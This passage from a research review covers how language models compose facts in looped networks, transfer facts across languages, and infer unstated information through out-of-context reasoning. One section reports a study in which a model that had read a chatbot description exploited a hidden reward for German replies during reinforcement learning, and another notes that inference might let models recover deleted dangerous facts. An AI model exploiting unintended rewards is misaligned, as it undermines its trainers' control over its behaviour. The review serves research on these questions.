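Looping fixes much of the failure, but the hardest questions are still those where both facts had appeared only on their own. Depth also matters, since a looped network with only 4 layers scored about 10 per cent on Test-OO.

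The second pass can use a stored fact only if the state that represents Otto after the first pass resembles the state produced by reading "Otto" in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the bridge entity's state in layer 5 and the state of the same name in layer 1 was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

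These results make it more plausible that GPT-6 Astra's looped design helps it follow longer chains of facts, but the networks tested here are far smaller and learned from much more regular data.

### When training covers every token

Wang and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the last item of each statement, whereas language models train on every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They used short sentences such as "Mara's boss is Otto" and "Mara's boss's home town is Arlow", about two separate groups of 500 entities. The training data contained single facts about both groups but two-hop sentences about only one. The test questions were about the other group, so they resembled Test-OO.

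A plain looped network, an ordinary 8-layer network and an earlier looped design called DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2 per cent of these questions, whichever tokens they trained on. The plain looped network had fewer two-hop examples to learn from than the networks that succeeded earlier. Its training data had only two two-hop sentences per fact in the first group, or four in a further test, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used 7.2, and Wang and colleagues 12.6 for their looped network. The test was also stricter because none of its entities had appeared in any two-hop sentence. Sharing layers may therefore be enough only when two-hop examples are plentiful.

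Zhang and Chen designed Baton, a family of looped networks, to work with less data. A plain looped network carries the bridge entity into its second pass in a hidden state. Baton converts that hidden state into a token embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. It does this by averaging the embeddings of the tokens the state predicts, weighted by their probabilities. If the state clearly predicts "Otto", the second pass receives almost exactly what it would receive if "Otto" were in the prompt.

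They propose three conditions for success:

1. Both steps use the same computation that answers questions about single facts.
2. The bridge entity enters the second step as a token embedding.
3. The second pass cannot simply copy an answer that the first pass has already found. If it could, training on single facts would not teach it to look them up.

A direct test supported the second condition. When the researchers gave the second pass the hidden state itself instead of an embedding, average accuracy at the end of training was 2 per cent rather than 99, although the first pass still found the right bridge entity almost every time.

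The table shows the average percentage of test questions that the three versions of Baton answered correctly, at their best and at the end of training.

| Version | Answers only: best | Answers only: end | Every token: best | Every token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100 | At least 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Baton-Q | 85 | 29 | 69 | 12 |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99 | 99 | 78 | 49 |

Baton-H fails when it trains on every token because the same hidden state has to represent the bridge entity and predict the next token. Just before "home town" in "Mara's boss's home town is Arlow", this state should represent Otto, but the loss trains it to predict "home town". The other two versions find the bridge entity in an additional state that isn't itself trained to predict a token. Baton-Q breaks the third condition because it can copy answers to single facts from its first pass. Baton-Q₀ prevents this copying and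 keeps its accuracy when it trains only on answers.

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions even when it trains on every token, so its decline from 78 to 49 per cent needs another explanation. During the decline, the network still usually found the bridge entity and answered every question about single facts in the second group. The errors arose in the second step. Zhang and Chen suspected that the random choice of training sentences caused them, since many different relations can follow "Mara's boss's". They replaced each uncertain next token with its average frequency in the training data, which raised the final accuracy to 73 per cent but did not stop the decline.

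In another version, Zhang and Chen trained the network on idealised probabilities that treated all entities alike. Accuracy still declined, but when they also trained the network to predict only the answer in the two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent. Learning to predict the other words in those sentences therefore seems to damage the second step, though Zhang and Chen do not know how.

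The networks had only about 3.4 million weights and were trained on a single sentence pattern, so large language models may not show the same decline. Still, the result shows that a network design can succeed when training covers only answers but fail or do much worse when it covers every token.

### The data and depth that longer chains need

A model trained on every token can still learn to combine some facts without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch in this way on questions with two, three or four steps. It learned to answer new questions of each length, but needed far more examples for questions with more steps. In the larger of their two invented worlds, every entity had 20 relations, and the questions started from 100 of the entities. The table shows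 the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that gave over 80 per cent accuracy.

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy was only 6.3 per cent with half as many four-step training questions. Most of the difficulty came from the number of possible combinations of relations, which rises twentyfold with each step. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from 20,000 examples.

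Training on two-step questions first, then adding three-step and finally four-step ones, reduced the number of four-step questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start left the number at 2 million. Gradual training apparently let the model build each lookup on those it had already learned.

When Yao and colleagues replaced hidden states in the four-step model, they found the lookups in order. Changing the first bridge entity had most effect in the first layer, changing the second had most effect in layers 2 and 3, and later ones mattered higher up. They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L that a chain of k steps can require:

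L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits used for each number in the network, d is the width of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the starting entity does not affect where the model directs its attention, and it concerns the hardest sets of relations.

The bound shows that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to the length of the chain, but it is too weak to explain failures on short chains. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains longer than that. The evidence that the model needs several layers for four steps comes from the experiments.

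### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The steps look less orderly in pretrained models answering natural questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Biran and colleagues' method to examine GPT-J-6B, from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions of two to four steps without written reasoning.

For two-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as the layer-by-layer account predicts. For four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

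One explanation is that a model recalls many possibly relevant facts in its lower layers, including likely final answers, and that attention in higher layers selects among them. The last words of the question may evoke an answer before the model has worked through the chain. When researchers disturbed the lower layers of GPT-J, the last few words mattered more to its answers than the entity at the start of the chain. In Llama, a stronger model, the starting entity mattered more.

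These results show that a model can answer correctly without a strict sequence of lookups, but not that it can combine arbitrary facts this way. The main analysis used only questions for which the model knew every single fact, but the model could still have guessed answers from the wording, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. Ye and colleagues also show that an entity can be readable from a hidden state before the network can use it. Liu and colleagues found no inversion for two-step questions, so their objection applies mainly to longer chains.

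### When fine-tuned facts do spread

Large pretrained models are less limited than small networks, where the results imply that a fact learned on its own should never work as a second step. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught the open model OLMo-7B new facts that formed either the first or the second step of a question. The model already knew the fact for the other step.

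A model that learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" needs that fact for the first step when asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. A model that learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" needs that fact for the second step when asked to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Balesni and colleagues had tested only the first arrangement. In OLMo, fine-tuning on the single facts moved the right answers up the ranking of possible answers in both arrangements, but only at some learning rates. Checking the ranking is also a weaker test than requiring the model to give the right answer.

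Feng and colleagues divide the relevant parts of the network into three groups. Informative components store the new fact, upstream components supply the input that retrieves it, and downstream components turn it into an answer. When the new fact is that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the informative components are mainly in the early and middle layers, and later layers supply the language spoken there. When the new fact is who Tokyo's mayor is, earlier layers identify Tokyo as the temple's location, and later layers store the new fact.

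Fine-tuning had stored new facts in both early and late layers, which explains why the model could use them in either step. When the researchers fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use new facts in the first step but not the second. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also reports two routes for retrieving fine-tuned facts, one while the model processes an entity's name and the other at the last token before the answer. The evidence comes from moving selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original.

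Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to draw such conclusions during pretraining, when they are trained on text about the implications of facts they have already learned. If so, the order of the training data should matter. In tests with OLMo and three other models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the models did not draw implications from new facts if all the examples of implications had come before the facts they depended on.

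This account does not fully explain why models fail to combine two invented facts. If fine-tuning stores each new fact in both early and late layers, Llama 3 8B should have been able to find Russ's wife, Hay, in the early layers and her birthplace in the late ones. One difference is that the bridge entities in Feng and colleagues' experiments, such as Tokyo, were familiar from pretraining, whereas Hay was new. The late layers may be unable to retrieve facts about a new name from the representation the early layers produce. Baton's reliance on token embeddings fits this explanation, but these experiments did not test it in a pretrained model.

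## Does a fact learned in one language transfer to others?

The actor Tobias Meister usually voices Brad Pitt in the German versions of Pitt's films. German text mentions this often, but text in most other languages hardly ever does. If a model learns the fact from German text and someone asks about it in Korean, only the language changes, since the question keeps the fact in the same direction and requires no second fact. If no Korean text states the fact, the answer to the Korean question is latent information.

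The source language is the language in which a fact appears in the training data, and a target language is any other language in which someone asks about that fact. The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy from the source language to the target languages.

### Separating transfer from facts learned twice

If a model has read a fact in German, a correct answer about it in Korean is weak evidence of transfer, because the model may have read the fact in Korean too. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in German and then in Korean, and its training text states 40 of the facts in both languages and 60 only in German. Correct Korean answers about those 60 facts are stronger evidence of transfer than correct Korean answers about the other 40.

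| Facts | Number | Right in German | Right in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in both languages | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| Stated only in German | 60 | 44 | 11 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 45 |

The model gives the right answer in Korean for 45 of the 80 facts it knows in German, or 56 per cent. But only the facts stated in German alone can show transfer, and the model gets 11 of those 44 right in Korean, or 25 per cent. Some of those 11 answers may be guesses. If a similar model that had never read the German text would get 5 of the 44 right in Korean, transfer accounts for only about 6 of them, or 14 per cent.

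*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction, using one benchmark for facts tied to another language and a second for facts also present in the question's language.

### ECLeKTic

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, used Wikipedia to estimate which facts that data states in only one language. They sampled articles from the July 2023 editions in 12 languages, choosing those with no counterpart in the other 11. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. Human annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge and added missing context, such as specifying the Israeli version of the programme in a Hebrew question about "Survivor". The researchers translated each of the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages.

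The main measure, overall success, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The transfer score is the share that it answers correctly in the target language, given that it answered them correctly in the source language. None of the eight models in the first test was a reasoning model. Gemini 2.0 Pro (2025) had the highest overall success, 41.6 per cent, and GPT-4o (2024) had the highest transfer score, 67 per cent.

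Facts transferred much more easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100 per cent from German to Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet, and 23.5 per cent from Portuguese to Japanese.

Goldman and colleagues also checked that the models could do the task when given the information. Including the Wikipedia passage in its original language in the prompt raised overall success for Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) from 34.5 to 94.3 per cent. The model could evidently read a passage in one language and answer in another, so its difficulty was in retrieving the fact from its weights. Without the passage, telling the model to use knowledge from other languages made almost no difference. Naming the source language raised the score to 41.4 per cent, and adding the article's original title raised it to 47.4.

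### Newer scores and a better measure

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models on ECLeKTic and argue that the transfer score is misleading because it rises when a model recalls facts more reliably, even if transfer has not improved. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time in every language, transfer is perfect. But its transfer score is only 50 per cent, because when it is right in the source language, it is right in the target language only half the time.

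The size of the gap is also misleading, because a model that knows few of the facts in the source language can only have a small gap. Gemma 3 1B (2025) had a gap of only 0.8 points on ECLeKTic, but it answered less than 6 per cent of the questions correctly even in the source language.

Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in each language and fitted the line

t = m × s,

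where s is the share of right answers in the source language and t is the average share in the target languages. The slope m, which they call the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score, is 100 per cent when a model does equally well in both. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Written reasoning | Right in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Off | 29.4 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
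| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | On | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | Minimal | 52.3 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | On | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | Default setting | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Default setting | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

With reasoning on, the transfer score rose by 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but the HAT score rose by only 3. Most of the improvement therefore came from better knowledge of the facts. Written reasoning had a larger effect on the HAT score, raising it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 95 per cent of the reasoning was in English, but Bajpai and colleagues did not see the models translate whole questions into English before answering.

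The average HAT score across the 20 models was 79 per cent between languages with the same script and 62 per cent between those with different scripts. Changing the script made almost no difference on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge.

All these scores use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, but a topic without a Korean article may still appear on Korean websites. Some questions also give away their answers. For example, one question is about which country AFN Bremerhaven was located in, and anyone who knows that Bremerhaven is in Germany can answer it. Both problems make transfer look better than it is.

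### When the question's language is a clue

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models in 13 languages with about 800 questions on which country a person, place or festival belongs to. Several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English. Llama 3 70B (2024) was wrong 2.4 per cent of the time in the language associated with the right country and 9.9 per cent of the time in other languages. For Gemma 2 2B (2024), the figures were 10 and 46 per cent.

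These differences probably overstate how badly transfer fails. In the first group, the right answer is always the country associated with the question's language, so a model could get every Arabic question there right by always answering "Saudi Arabia".

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, avoided this by machine-translating multiple-choice questions written in Chinese, Korean or Arabic into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (2025) was less accurate on the translations, falling from 72 to 61 per cent on the Chinese questions, from 78 to 68 on the Korean and from 84 to 77 on the Arabic. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) did better on the Arabic questions in English, so a model's command of the language matters as well. Telling Gemini to "think in Chinese" about the translated Chinese questions recovered about 3 of the roughly 10 points it had lost.

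### Removing facts from the Persian text

A cleaner test controls the training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model with 572 million weights, trained on English, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some English text to preserve what it had already learned.

They chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and trained several copies of the model, each on a different version of the Persian text. One version left out every sentence that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton. Another left out every sentence that mentioned Einstein or the subject of any other fact, which removed 8.5 per cent of the text. A control version left out a similar amount at random but kept all sentences about the facts.

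For each fact, the model rated five versions of a Persian sentence, one with the right answer and four with wrong ones, without writing out any reasoning. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Random wrong answers came from other facts of the same type. Hard wrong answers were close to the truth. For a capital, they could be the country's largest non-capital city or the capitals of its neighbours. Hard answers leave fewer associative cues, such as an Iranian-sounding name that points to the only Iranian city on the list.

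| Persian training text | Right in Persian, random options | Right in Persian, hard options | Right in Persian if right in English, hard options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Complete | 61.6 | 46.6 | 59.7 |
| No sentences with both subject and answer | 54.2 | 40.0 | 48.9 |
| No mention of the subject | 42.4 | 32.4 | 39.9 |
| Random sentences removed | 61.4 | 47.2 | 61.6 |

Removing only the sentences that contained both names left much of the evidence in place, presumably because a document can mention Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. After every mention of the subject was removed, the model was right in Persian for 39.9 per cent of the facts it got right in English. The model that had never trained on Persian scored 27.5 per cent, so only about 12 of the 39.9 points are evidence of transfer.

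Some knowledge did transfer, however. The model trained without the subjects did 15.5 points better in Persian on facts it got right in English than on those it got wrong, compared with only 3.4 points for the model without any Persian. Lucky guesses in English also make transfer look weaker than it is. A model that knew 40 per cent of the facts and guessed the rest would score 52 per cent, about what this one scored in English, and nearly a quarter of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which could not carry over to Persian.

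### Which facts reached Persian

The facts that transferred were mostly about subjects that English text mentions very often. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English training text, accuracy in Persian was close to that of the model without any Persian. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, the model correctly answered in Persian 46 to 51 per cent of the facts it knew in English. Even for often-mentioned subjects, learning the facts directly from Persian text worked far better. The model trained on the complete Persian text reached 82 per cent on subjects with over a million mentions.

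Results also depended on the type of fact. After the removal, the model could still name a capital city's country in 48 per cent of cases, down from 96. It never learned where people had died, even from the complete text, so those questions can't be used to test transfer.

Facts about globally famous subjects transferred 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for facts about Iranian or other Persian-speaking culture. The second figure comes from only about 24 facts, because the model got 21 per cent of the Persian-related facts right in English, which is hardly better than guessing. Oji and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely English text mentions the Persian-related subjects. A typical one appeared 284 times, compared with 196,000 times for a typical famous subject.

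The experiment used one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts. The task was also unusually hard, because removing every mention of Einstein also removed the Persian spelling of his name. The model may have kept the fact from its English training but failed to recognise whom the Persian sentence was about.

### Three explanations

Researchers disagree about why facts transfer poorly between languages. One explanation is that models store facts separately for each language, so a fact learned in German is effectively missing when someone asks in Korean. Two other explanations imply that the model has the fact but has trouble recalling it.

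| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Separate storage | Reading a fact in one language hardly improves answers in another, and asking repeatedly does not help |
| Names not linked across scripts | The gap is largest for names in a different script, and restoring the original spelling narrows it |
| Noisier answers | Answers in the target language scatter around the source-language answer, and a majority vote narrows the gap |

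### Evidence for separate storage

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages at once. They added documents about 2,048 invented facts, with each fact appearing about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much each appearance improved multiple-choice answers, again without written reasoning:

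accuracy in A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B).

The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much reading a fact in language B improves accuracy on questions in language A, relative to reading it in language A. If 100 more Arabic documents raise accuracy in Arabic by 10 points and 100 more English ones raise it by 1 point, the ratio is 10 per cent. The measured ratio for English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, was 0.9 per cent in a model with 360 million weights and 5.9 per cent in one with 7 billion.

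To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic with a second copy of English. The copy had the same words and grammar but a different number for every token, so the two languages shared no tokens. The ratio was about zero, even in a model with 7 billion weights. Different tokens are therefore enough to stop facts from transferring, even when grammar and culture are the same.

They then replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order. This raised the ratio from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent in the smaller model. When a shuffled dictionary matched the Arabic words with unrelated English tokens, the ratio was only 3 per cent. Shared tokens help when they have shared meanings, but a ratio of 12.6 per cent still leaves most of the failure unexplained.

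Nearly complete separation between languages is hard to reconcile with transfer scores of 60 to 80 per cent on ECLeKTic. Commercial models are much larger, many can reason before they answer, and they may have been trained on some of the facts in several languages. The small models show that training can produce very little transfer by default, but the largest models may achieve more.

### Evidence about names

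*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, by Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), reports 13 per cent lower accuracy when the source and target languages have different scripts. Starting a model's English reasoning with a name in its original language helped most on questions that crossed scripts. Fine-tuning models to reason about ambiguous spellings also narrowed the gap considerably.

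Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found a similar effect in Gemini 2.0 models. Using the original spelling of names in otherwise translated ECLeKTic questions closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap. The original spelling also reveals the source language, but merely naming that language had helped Gemini 2.0 Flash much less.

A model can give a wrong answer in one language because it misreads a name. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, it mistook the name for Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

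But unfamiliar spelling cannot be the whole explanation. Piratla and colleagues describe a question from the Hindi Wikipedia about Pavagadh, a name they found on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Gemini answered it correctly in almost every language. Across the questions they checked, the number of languages in which a name appeared hardly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly.

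### Evidence that answers are noisier

Piratla and colleagues mainly argue that models often give the same answer in the target language, but less reliably. In one example, they ask Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established. In Hindi, it confidently gives the correct answer, 1992. In other languages, its answers vary but centre on roughly the right year.

Suppose a model, when asked for a year in Hindi, answers 1992 in 80 per cent of cases, and 1990 and 1994 in 10 per cent each. The table compares two ways its Hebrew answers might go wrong.

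| Hebrew answers | 1990 | 1992 | 1994 | Chance that one Hindi and one Hebrew answer agree | Agreement after a vote among many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 30% | 40% | 30% | 38% | Almost certain |
| Biased | 50% | 20% | 30% | 24% | Almost never |

The 38 per cent is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3. A vote makes agreement more common if the disagreement comes from noise, but rarer if the model favours a different year in Hebrew.

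The researchers took ten answers per question from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between the source and target languages narrowed as they combined more answers. They estimate that about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic questions fit the noisy pattern. The gap almost vanished when a model was confident in the source language. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised overall success from 50.9 to 54.8 per cent for GPT-5 and from 23.7 to 35.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

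The 90 per cent figure is less certain than the general pattern. Piratla and colleagues converted ECLeKTic answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averaged these over all 11 target languages. If a model tended to give years that were too early in Hebrew and too late in Korean, these errors could cancel out.

Noise also describes the errors but does not explain them, and Piratla and colleagues say they do not know why answers vary more in target languages. A half-recognised name could be one reason, so that explanation is compatible with noise. Noise does rule out fully separate storage, because if the model had no access to the Hindi fact, there would be no reason for its Hebrew guesses to centre on 1992.

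### Similar representations, different answers

Other researchers have found that language models represent many concepts, including grammatical ones, similarly across languages. It may therefore seem puzzling that a model would know a fact in one language but not another.

Part of the answer is that two representations can have the same structure without being connected. In the experiment with two copies of English, the model arranged the tokens of each copy in a similar pattern, and Gaber and colleagues could largely convert one pattern into the other with a linear transformation. But the model had not learned to match the patterns itself, and the embedding of a word in one copy was not close to that of the same word in the other.

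A model can share general concepts across languages without sharing individual facts. It can solve a sum in any language once it understands the question, but recalling who dubs Brad Pitt depends on linking one particular name to another. This may be why a change of script lowered scores on ECLeKTic but not in mathematics.

A model can answer incorrectly in one language even when it stores the fact in a form shared across languages. Some studies that Piratla and colleagues cite suggest that models recall an answer in a form close to English and then fail to convert it into the language of the question. In such cases, a researcher would find the right answer in the middle layers even though the model gives a wrong one.

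Training can also weaken a connection that already exists. Gaber and colleagues initially gave matching words in the two copies of English identical embeddings, then let training change them. The embeddings drifted apart, and reading a fact in one copy helped the model 79 per cent as much as reading it in the other. When the researchers kept the embeddings identical throughout, the figure was nearly 100 per cent.

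## When do models infer what no training document states?

Reversed facts, two-hop questions and questions in another language all rely on one or two facts that training documents state outright. Models can sometimes go further, acting on a description without having seen anyone follow it, or working out a fact that is evident only from thousands of documents taken together.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning is in the context window. The reasoning may happen during training or while the network computes its answer. Direct answers to two-hop questions count, but other tests give stronger evidence that weights can support such inferences.

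### A chatbot that answers in German

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots doing their tasks. At test time, the prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot without writing out its reasoning.

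When the researchers trained the largest GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, it did the right task at most 6 per cent of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. Without this training, it scored 2 per cent, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, accuracy rose to 17 per cent. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked in a new way, so their main difficulty was acting on them.

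A harder version split the information across documents. Some stated that Pangolin answers in German, and others that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. The prompts mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". Llama 1 13B had the best average score, at 9 per cent, but with one of the prompts GPT-3 replied in German to most questions.

Even a weak tendency of this kind can have large effects. Berglund and colleagues then trained Llama 1 7B with rewards for writing film reviews. A positive tone earned up to 1 point and a reply in German earned 10, but the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 training steps, models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88 per cent of the time, while models trained on the same data without those descriptions never found the larger reward.

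### Hidden values behind many observations

In the chatbot experiment, each fact appeared in a training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested models on facts that no training document stated. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave one small piece of evidence about a hidden value, then asked about the value itself.

In one task, the model had to identify a city that appeared in the training documents only under a code name such as "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually leaves two possible points, and a third distance can be enough to tell which is correct. No single document is enough to identify the city, and the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away so that a nearby city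 could not reveal the answer.

They trained ten GPT-3.5 models on about 5,000 such documents for each of five cities. Without writing out any reasoning, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. The models could also use the answer to work out something else about the city. When asked which food is common there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent.

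The other four tasks followed the same plan, again without written reasoning.

| What one training document shows | Hidden value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between coins |
| One input and output of a named function | The function, such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions |
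| Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Whether a sum of named variables is odd or even | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80 per cent on average |

The coin task shows most clearly that models can pool evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on the 80 per cent coin gave "80 per cent" a higher probability than models trained on the 70 per cent coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities alone to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

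Most tests also measured how often a model gave the correct answer for one code name when asked about another. A model that tended to answer "x + 14" regardless of the question would do so equally often for either name, so this habit cannot explain the results.

The models could also find a function's input from its output, although they were trained only to predict outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this isn't a true exception to the reversal curse, because the models had already learned in pretraining how to invert simple functions. No such general knowledge would help a model infer an invented director from an invented film title.

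However, GPT-3.5 struggled to define functions that both multiplied and added. It beat the baseline by only 6 points when applying one learned function to the result of another, even though it had practised this with other functions. Results varied with the training run and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

Deleting every sentence that states a dangerous fact may therefore not stop a model from learning it. However, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences this would require.

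### When the prompt does worse than the weights

In most of the experiments so far, models used information better when it was in the prompt, but Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite. When they put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without allowing written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. It essentially failed on cities, coins and the odd-or-even sums. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

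The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents and the researchers chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. GPT-4 also did better from the prompt in preliminary tests. Even so, the result suggests that GPT-3.5 inferred the city during training. If it can't work out a city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling distances from training when it answers.

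### Learning to run a program from its code

A program's code specifies the steps but not the output for a given input, so the output is latent information. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on a program's code could run the program when the prompt contained only its name and an input.

One experiment trained models on generated Python functions, short pieces of code that turn one whole number into another through loops, conditions and arithmetic. In the first stage, the models trained on the code of 100 functions along with worked examples of running them. In the second stage, they trained on the code of 100 new functions with no examples. Qwen3-14B (2025) then ran the new functions correctly 37 per cent of the time on average. Either stage alone produced little or no success. Varying the wording of the prompts that introduced the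 code was also essential.

Models did better when they wrote out the intermediate steps, though the larger ones could run some functions without doing so. They were more reliable still when the code was in the prompt. But after the first stage, reading a new function's code in the second taught a model about as much as up to 100 worked examples. In a separate test with invented grammars, models that had seen only the rules wrote valid sentences far more often than chance, without written reasoning.

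*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that what models learned from fine-tuning on invented algorithms in Python alone carried over to other programming languages.

### From behaviour back to a name

A model might also reason from an observation to its most likely explanation, which philosophers call abduction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (2024) on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots: Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model to give its name and describe its behavior. They asked for the name first, which left little room for written reasoning.

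After one or more sample replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time. It did so 49 per cent of the time with no sample replies, so part of this success came from a prior preference for the name. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

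Imran and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model that had first read Axolotl's description reached one half after four rounds, while a model that had not read it needed all seven. The description evidently made the behaviour easier to learn. But the model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round and less often after that, even as the behaviour grew stronger. It is therefore unclear whether recognising the chatbot caused the faster learning.

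The German result has two possible explanations. The model may infer from the replies that the speaker answers in German, and then recall which chatbot does so. Or training may have placed the name and the description close together inside the network, so that German text activates both. Only the first would let a model identify which chatbot could not have written the replies. Imran and colleagues mention this question but did not test it.

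### Association in place of inference

Lampinen and colleagues give the second explanation for the chatbot experiments, that a few steps of association may lead from Latent to German without any real inference. To see how far association can go, they built an artificial world of 1,100 entities arranged in a tree of categories, and trained small models from scratch on 11,000 documents about it. The models then answered multiple-choice questions with 64 options. Some questions reversed a fact and others required a syllogism. The hardest were about categories for which the training data stated only the parent category, so a model had to work out everything else.

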